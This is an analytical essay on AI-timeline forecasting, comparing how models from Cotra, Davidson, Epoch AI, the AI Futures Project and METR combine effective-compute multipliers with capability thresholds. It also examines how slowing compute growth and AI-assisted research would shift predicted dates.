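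Over ten years, a 16-month halving time multiplies efficiency by about 180, and a halving time of two to three years multiplies it by 10 to 32. The 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues later found for language models compounds to about 20,000. If that rate is nearer the truth, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction and her forecast date was too late. At today's growth rates, making up the missing factor of 600 to 2,000 would take between two and three years. It would have taken longer in Cotra's projections, where compute grew more slowly. Her reason for the adjustment was sensible, but no one could tell from the ImageNet results whether the adjustment was right.

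Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model keeps this kind of threshold, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP, and adds a feedback loop. The model splits AI research into many tasks, and AI systems take over more of them as effective compute rises. This speeds up research and raises the multiplier further. How sudden the speedup is depends on the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of the tasks and automating all of them.

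With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's essay *AI Futures Model* (2025). Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than expected, and updating the model for this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing the growth rates moves the date this much because the threshold stays fixed.

### The Direct Approach

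Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its estimate on a scaling law for text instead of on the brain. It estimates how much compute a model would need before a human judge could hardly tell its scientific papers from real ones.

Each token of a model's output gives evidence about whether the model or a human wrote it. On average, that evidence equals the model's loss above the irreducible level, L − E. A perfect judge who wants odds of ten to one therefore needs to read about ln 10 / (L − E) tokens. Epoch AI's median guess is that human judges need 53 times as many.

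The judge should be unable to tell the model's text from a human's for some number of tokens, which by default ranges from 2,000 to 222,000, with a midpoint of about 21,000. A perfect judge would need 53 times fewer tokens, or about 400. The loss must then be within 0.006 of the irreducible level, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP under the Chinchilla scaling law. Epoch AI treats such figures as upper bounds because someone may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moves them closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, which lowers this example to about 10³¹·⁴ FLOP.

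The multiplier comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet, which found a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI multiplies this rate by a "domain transfer multiplier", a guess based on a staff poll about how much faster or slower progress will be for transformative models than for image recognition. Its median in the published specification is about 0.66, which would cut the yearly gain from 2.5× to 1.8×.

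With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view. Users can see the transfer assumption and change it if they disagree. But no experiment supports the 0.66, and the threshold depends on text loss while the multiplier depends on photographs.

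### GATE and what one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of how automation would change the world economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can do, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more compute. With median settings, the model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

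*GATE* sets the threshold for automating every task at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, a rough central value from Cotra's report, and users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The multiplier starts at 1 in 2025 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, which doubles it about once a year. *GATE* cites the image and language studies by Hernandez and Brown, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Ho and colleagues.

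The threshold and the multiplier in *GATE* have different baselines. Cotra asked how much compute 2020 methods would need, while the multiplier is relative to 2025 methods. At the model's own rate, five years of progress should lower the threshold by a factor of about 30. The explanation of the threshold doesn't mention this correction, though an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude is small compared with a range of eight orders of magnitude.

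*GATE* is frank about what a single effective-compute number leaves out:

- **New abilities.** Some improvements make existing tasks cheaper, while others make new tasks possible. A new architecture might do the second without saving much compute on the first.
- **Scale.** An improvement may be worth more in a large training run than in a small one.
- **Steps that must happen in order.** Adding chips doesn't speed these up, and delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP.
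- **Data.** Suitable data may be scarce or expensive, especially for physical work.

The limit on moving data could greatly affect the forecast. In the model, the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below the threshold for full automation. By default, better algorithms can contribute at most 4 of these orders of magnitude, and letting models compute for longer when answering can contribute at most 2.5. Physical compute has to supply at least the other 4.3, so full automation requires a training run of at least 10³⁰ FLOP, which is well inside the range where the limit might apply.

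### A threshold from the time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence about the threshold than comparisons with the brain. Its AI Futures Model first forecasts the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The original version, from December 2025, works roughly like this:

1. Estimate how fast effective compute has been growing.
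2. Compare this with METR's time horizons to find how much extra effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes.
3. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would need.
4. Work out how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon.
5. Project compute, research staff and AI's own contribution to research, and find the date when effective compute gets there.

Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months, and an automated coder needs a horizon 8 doublings longer than today's. If effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude brings 2 doublings, so the threshold is 4 orders of magnitude away. If effective compute grows by only 1 order of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude brings 3 doublings, so the threshold is 2.7 orders of magnitude away. In both cases, the automated coder arrives in 32 months, because 8 doublings at 4 months each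 take 32 months.

The estimated size of past progress can therefore be wrong without changing the forecast date. In a discussion of the model, one of its developers estimated that GPT-5 had about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. The average slope from the Rosetta Stone study converts the same difference in capability to only about 500 times, but both figures lead to the same date if the trend continues unchanged.

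The model's dates differ from a simple extrapolation because the AI Futures Project expects the trend to change. Growth in compute and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and later doublings of the horizon may be easier than earlier ones. In most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards general intelligence.

In its mid-2026 revision, the AI Futures Project corrected a mistake that made steps 2 and 5 use different growth rates. The earlier code calibrated the horizon against the progress humans would have made without AI's help, then projected progress with that help included. In the example above, suppose effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year but the calibration assumes 1.2. Each order of magnitude then seems to bring 2.5 doublings of the horizon, the threshold seems to be 3.2 orders of magnitude away, and the forecast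 puts the automated coder 26 months away instead of 32.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

The date depends heavily on whether the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical case in which the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows steadily. A work-month is 167 hours and a work-year is 2,000.

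| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Years to a horizon of one work-month | Years to 100 work-years | Years to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 4.0 | 12.5 | Never |
| The same | 3.4 | 8.1 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 2.9 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 10% shorter | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

The choice of curve changes the date by a year and a half if an automated coder needs a horizon of a month, and by more than eight years if it needs a horizon of 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says he doesn't know which of these horizons would be enough.

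In the last row, the horizon becomes unlimited after ten times as long as the first doubling takes, however short the starting horizon is, so the data on current systems has little influence on the date. The pseudonymous blogger titotal had criticised the group's earlier model, published with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, for depending so much on the assumed shape of this curve.

The December 2025 model still depends on the assumption that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to an ordinary exponential delays the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. One commenter who made the same switch on the model's website got 2042. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that varying this one parameter moves the date from 2028 to 2049. The post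 proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, and suggests that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle how fast the doublings get easier.

The AI Futures Project's main argument for a superexponential curve is that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length. AI's time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. A reader objected that even a superintelligent system would be finite, so its horizon could keep growing from 10 years to 100 to 1,000 without becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project agreed that exponentials are much more common in general but argued that time horizons are an exception. It reasoned that if the horizon is the task length beyond which it is better to hire a human, a system that outperforms humans at every length has no such limit.

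That reply answers the objection but leaves open when the curve starts to bend and how sharply. Kokotajlo accepts that the change could also come as a sudden jump. The recent speed-up in METR's trend may not be the start of that bend. Kokotajlo leans towards another explanation, that companies rapidly increased reinforcement learning from 2024, partly because benchmarks that nobody expects to be superexponential sped up too. If the recent doubling time of about four months continues as an ordinary exponential, his other settings give 2030, only a year later than the superexponential version.

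The AI Futures Project did change other parts of its model substantially. With median settings, the *AI 2027* model reached a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027, and the new model reaches it in December 2031. About two of the five years of delay came from a smaller boost to research from early AI systems. The old model left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug exaggerated the boost. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. The group says these modelling changes moved its views more than new evidence did.

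Some of the forecast still comes from outside the model. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data. The model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

### The 2026 revisions

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his assumed doubling time for the horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. In the invented example, going from 5.5 months to 4 would by itself bring a horizon of one work-month forward by 11 months if every doubling took the same time.

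The AI Futures Project now says the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. Critics of the method make much the same points. The project's mid-2026 revision added two other ways to set the threshold and gave the most weight to coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

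A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo assumes that AI currently makes programmers 2 times as productive, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as productive, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. The uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04×, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4×. With the same doubling time, the automated coder would be 44 months away under the first estimate and 13 months away under the second. Forecasters using this method don't have to choose a horizon, but their forecast depends on how well programmers can judge their own productivity. Someone replying to METR's post similarly doubted that uplift would give much narrower ranges than time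 horizons.

This simplified version extrapolates directly, without a compute variable, and the AI Futures Project reports that its results are similar to the full model's. Unlike the simplified version, the full model can be used to estimate what would happen if compute growth slowed or AI research sped up.

The other new method starts from revenue. Across past models, revenue at the leading AI company has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn and works back to the effective compute required. Revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as the share of compute a company uses to serve customers, so the AI Futures Project adjusts for them by judgement.

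All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a small reason, because the methods share the same projections of compute and research. They differ mainly in the threshold, and the same people chose the threshold parameters. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but it can't rule out unconscious bias, and Lifland saw the simplified model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

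The revision also made the link between effective compute and capability explicit. The website now shows the ECI by default, because the AI Futures Project points out that effective compute can't be defined without a capability measure. It also finds the idea that one compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught". The model converts effective compute to ECI with a straight line chosen to match the current score, 161 at the time, and the current growth of 15 points a year:

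ECI = 161 + 15 × (increase in log effective compute) / (current yearly increase).

If effective compute keeps growing at its current rate, the fraction rises by 1 each year and the forecast is 15 points a year, whatever that rate is. Any other forecast has to come from the model's assumptions about how that rate will change.

### Giving algorithms the same effect as compute

To calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating on its own, Cunningham and colleagues needed to know how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Nobody has measured this directly, so they assume that capability depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and compute (C). A 1% improvement in algorithms then has the same effect as 1% more compute, and they can use the compute slope, about 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute, for both.

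The 15% threshold for research productivity discussed earlier comes from this slope. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the forecasting model's condition for self-sustaining acceleration if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The 6.5 comes from a regression of ECI on log compute across many models. If that regression leaves out release dates, its slope is probably too steep. In the Rosetta Stone study, leaving them out gave a slope of 0.22, compared with 0.168 within model families. Correcting for a proportionally equal bias here would lower 6.5 to about 5 and raise the productivity threshold to about 20%.

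A slope of 5 would also remove most of the mismatch between their multiplier and the ECI trend, which would then imply a multiplier that grows about 3.4× a year, close to the 3× they import. This is weak support because the figures cover different periods.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the assumption of a shared slope fails if improvements are worth more at larger scale. In their extreme case, min(A, C) × C, more compute can raise capability while better algorithms add nothing. A scaling study would correctly measure the response to compute but not the response to algorithms. Evidence that the ECI rises steadily with log compute has the same limitation.

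Their condition also depends on which capability is measured. AI could get much better at the narrow skills that speed up AI research without improving as fast at other work. The relevant slope is for research skills, and a general index such as the ECI may not capture it.

### How could a question about effective compute be resolved?

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study of forecasts about faster AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts in the study gave a median probability of 20% to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave it 8%.

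To decide whether effective compute was growing three times as fast, someone would have to measure a quantity that isn't recorded. One option is to use a capability score. If the compute slope stays the same, growth in effective compute triples exactly when growth in the score does, so the comparison doesn't require knowing the slope. On the ECI, the pace would have to rise from about 14 points a year to 42. But forecasters could have predicted the ECI directly, which would have made the question easier to understand.

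The answer could also depend on the score used. If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less effective compute than the last, and the first takes 5.5 months, the horizon will be growing three times as fast after about three years even though effective compute has grown steadily. A judge using time horizons would say the acceleration had happened, but one using a score that rises linearly with log effective compute would not.

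A developer could try to measure effective compute by training models with a fixed 2025 method until they matched each year's best system. But if effective compute grows 15× a year, matching the best system after three years would take about 3,400 times the compute of the largest 2025 run. Nobody could afford that, so the developer would have to extrapolate from smaller runs. Testing how little compute new methods need to match a 2025 model would be much cheaper, but it would measure catch-up instead of progress at the frontier. A usable question would have to name the capability measure, the reference algorithm and the source of the compute figures in advance.

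### Shared data or assumed transfer

The table shows whether each model depends mainly on transfer or on shared data. A model depends on shared data when one capability trend largely determines both the growth of effective compute and the threshold.

| Model | What it forecasts | Source of the multiplier | Source of the threshold | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | ImageNet, slowed by judgement | Brain and evolution | Transfer |
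| Davidson, 2023 | AI automation and takeoff | Research inputs, starting from past software progress | Mostly the brain | Transfer |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Transformative AI | ImageNet, adjusted by a staff poll | Scaling law for text, plus guesses about human judges | Transfer, stated openly |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Automation and economic growth | Image and language studies, then research spending | Cotra's report | Transfer, with mismatched baselines |
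| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder, then superintelligence | Model of research inputs, calibrated to recent progress | METR's time-horizon trend | Shared data while growth is steady |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | The same milestones | The same model, tied to the ECI trend | Coding uplift, revenue or time horizon | Shared data, plus judgement about the milestone |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | Language-model loss | Derived from the multiplier, research growth and ECI slope | Transfer from loss to ECI and from compute to algorithms |

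## What the compute term predicts when compute growth changes

A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow can't just extend the capability trend, because that trend comes from a period of fast compute growth. A slowdown is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so producing computing power much faster would take dramatic economic changes. Data centres are also growing more slowly than training compute has. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2× a year, compared with 5× a year for training compute since 2020. Training runs could still grow faster than data centres if they last longer or use several sites.

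### A law that ties algorithms to experiments

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* derives the effect of a slowdown in three steps. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker first assume that effective compute determines the time horizon, Y, through some function F:

Y = F(A × C).

They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments. Their equation is a standard one in the economics of innovation:

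dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the multiplier's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments push that rate up, and better algorithms push it down because the easy ideas are gone. If E grows steadily, the two forces come into balance when

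growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

The ratio λ/β is the r from the earlier section on trend extrapolation. Compute has grown so fast that the multiplier should get halfway to this balance within months.

The third step assumes that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, so both grow at the same rate, c. If F is a power law with exponent k, the horizon grows at the rate k(1 + r)c, so halving c halves the horizon's growth rate.

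The forecast needs only the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which equals k(1 + r), and not separate values for A, k and r. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated this ratio for OpenAI, the company with the most data available. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into operations with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilization. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio was about 1.

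With their measured slope of 0.454, a ratio of 1 implies that r is about 1.2. In an appendix, they cite a separate estimate of r = 0.95 for OpenAI, which would make the ratio 0.89. The two results are close, although the 0.95 comes from a version of the law that also counts researchers' labour.

### The half of the model that the test covers

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 experiment described earlier tests the first equation. If F is a power law, log horizon should rise with log compute at the same slope in both families, and a single slope did fit both well. The horizon estimates are rough because the team ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

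Whitfill, Snodin and Becker warn that the result doesn't support their model in particular, because any model with a constant slope would pass the same test. A larger gap is that the experiment compares AI models that share the same algorithms, so it can't show how algorithms respond to research compute. The claim that halving compute growth halves horizon growth depends on that response.

Another calculation includes human researchers' labour as well as compute. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small even though the calculation gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research, partly because training compute also raises the horizon directly.

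### Delays under OpenAI's projection

Under OpenAI's spending plans, as reported in 2025, its compute stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed that growth would then stay at the 2029–2030 rate. In their model, AI systems reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the past trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

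A slowdown delays more demanding milestones longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If each doubling of the horizon takes 14 months instead of 7, a milestone three doublings away when the slowdown starts arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. If extra compute also becomes less useful as models grow, as the curved version of the fit suggests, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

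The delay also depends on how fast the horizon was growing beforehand. The forecast uses the 2019–2025 trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months. With an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, 6.2 doublings short of a work-month of 167 hours. At seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches a work-month in March 2029. At 131 days per doubling, it does so in October 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay it.

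Nobody can check this milestone yet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and a work-month is more than three doublings beyond that. METR added the warning in May 2026, the same day it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At seven months per doubling, that error alone would shift a milestone's predicted date by about eight months.

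### Halving compute growth in the 0.55 example

In the earlier example, capability rises by 0.55 units a year while compute grows 4.5× a year. If the growth rate of log compute halves, so that compute grows 2.1× a year, the predicted gain in capability depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. The table gives the new yearly gain for each compute slope.

| What happens to algorithmic progress | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
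|---|---|---|---|
| It continues as before | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Half of it slows with compute | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| All of it slows with compute | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In the top row, a flatter slope means a smaller loss, because compute contributed less to begin with. In the bottom row, compute and the multiplier both grow half as fast, so the gain halves whatever the slope is.

Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take 1.9 years on the original trend. If compute growth slows, it would take 2.3 to 2.6 years if algorithmic progress continues as before, and 3.8 years if all algorithmic progress slows with compute. The choice of slope changes the answer by a few months, while the assumption about algorithms changes it by more than a year. Researchers have mostly worked on estimating the slope and the multiplier, but answering this question requires knowing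 how the multiplier responds to compute.

Which row applies also depends on which kind of compute slows down. If a company stops enlarging its training runs but keeps expanding its experiments, the top row applies even under the law that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use. If the company runs short of chips for everything, the bottom row applies. Scale-dependent improvements make the bottom row more likely in both cases, because existing methods would improve smaller training runs less.

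### The speed-up of 2024

A recent change in capability growth offers a rough test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024, though the same method often found breaks in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI later reported a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024.

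To cause this break, compute growth would have had to rise from 4.5× to about 19× a year if algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth. If algorithms instead improve at a steady rate of their own, compute has to account for the whole change, and with a slope of 0.168 its growth would have had to rise to about 33× a year. Epoch AI's records show no growth close to either rate. Most of the best-performing models of the two and a half years after GPT-4, a period that includes the break, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

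Neither version of the compute chain predicted the speed-up, but both can fit it with a higher multiplier. The speed-up also undermines the derivation of the slowdown model, which starts from the observation that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. If the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 while compute growth stayed the same, the ratio of their growth rates is now about 1.6 instead of 1, so either k or r in k(1 + r) has changed, or both have.

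Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute for each answer. Forecasters can't tell from the record how much each change contributed to the speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about 10× a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. On that view, the speed-up came from a part of compute that most estimates leave out.

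The shape of the time-horizon scale could create an apparent change of pace, but it probably doesn't explain the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The conversion formula in the Rosetta Stone study gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, from December 2024, about 46 minutes. The leading models thus crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range before the horizon trend sped up, which suggests that the scale exaggerated progress before the speed-up rather than after it.

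### A year of gains without a larger known training run

The period from mid-2025 to mid-2026 looks like a better test, because the record for the largest known training run did not change. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual growth rate, the record would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Capability kept rising. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3-pro an ECI score of 147.5 in June 2025 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 a year later, a gain of 15 points compared with the trend of 14.

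Suppose training compute really didn't grow that year. With a slope of 5 to 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute, the range discussed in the previous section, compute growing 5× a year accounts for 8 to 10.5 of the 14 points. The compute chain then predicts:

- a gain of 3.5 to 6 points if algorithms kept improving as before, or if they depend on experiments and experimental compute stayed on trend
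- no gain if algorithms improve only as fast as training compute grows.

Both predictions are far below 15. A forecaster could still keep the model by concluding that the multiplier grew 10× to 20× that year. When compute grows 5×, the same slopes imply that the multiplier grows 1.7× to 3.3×.

The premise is doubtful, however. Grok 4 never led the ECI, so each new leader could have used more compute than the last without the overall compute record changing. Developers also keep most of their compute figures secret, and one speculative estimate mentioned earlier puts the training compute of some 2026 models well above Grok 4's. The same doubt applies to Anson Ho's observation for Epoch AI that capabilities had kept rising without much growth in training compute.

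Total compute budgets follow a different trend from training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Each dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier, so the companies' computing power may be growing by roughly 6× and 4.5× a year. These figures include the compute that serves customers, so they are only a rough guide to growth in research compute.

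Growth in the world's chip supply did slow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Leading developers could still increase their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the supply, because most AI compute probably goes to other users. They used much of the compute they bought for experiments. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic considers such experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly pretraining run.

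If research budgets are the right measure of compute, the slowdown model does better. Budgets kept growing, so it predicts steady progress, and the ECI has risen steadily since September 2024. The model still can't explain why the ECI now rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Since budgets never slowed, the period provides little evidence about how a real shortage of compute would affect algorithmic progress.

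Direct extrapolation has done well in the meantime. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, predicted a best score of about 166 in September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. That is only one result, and the forecast's 90% interval was about 162 to 171.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and training compute, whose month-to-month changes outsiders can't see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from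 AI systems, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

This is better evidence than the public record because METR saw actual compute figures. It is still hard to evaluate from outside because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4× when METR included other companies' models.

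METR's conclusion about training compute leaves research compute open. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

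software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI systems. To double the pace of progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and research compute would also double the pace, with labour accounting for only 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half. Tadepalli infers this from incentives rather than from Anthropic's records, though the company's fast-growing spending on compute is consistent with it.

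Greenblatt's equation falls between the extremes in the table above, because a shortage of research compute would slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. The equation conflicts with Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumption that only experimental compute limits research. They acknowledge that their model stops applying once AI research can accelerate itself without more compute. If METR is right about the role of AI assistance, that model may already leave out an important part of how Anthropic makes progress.

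AI assistance also depends on compute, because the AI systems that help with research run on chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A company short of chips would have to choose how to divide them among training runs, experiments, AI assistants and paying customers. Assistants that work better and use less compute would ease that trade-off, but in a general chip shortage it is still hard to believe the top row of the table, where algorithmic progress continues as before.

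Even a clear slowdown in compute growth would take time to show whether algorithmic progress slows with it. Suppose growth in both training and experiment compute falls from 5× a year to 2.2×, about the rate at which the largest data centre is due to grow. The ECI should then rise by 9 to 10 points a year if algorithmic progress continues as before, and by 7 if it slows in proportion to compute growth. After two years, the two forecasts would be 4 to 6 points apart, less than the nine-point width of the interval that Epoch AI gives for the next record-setting model.
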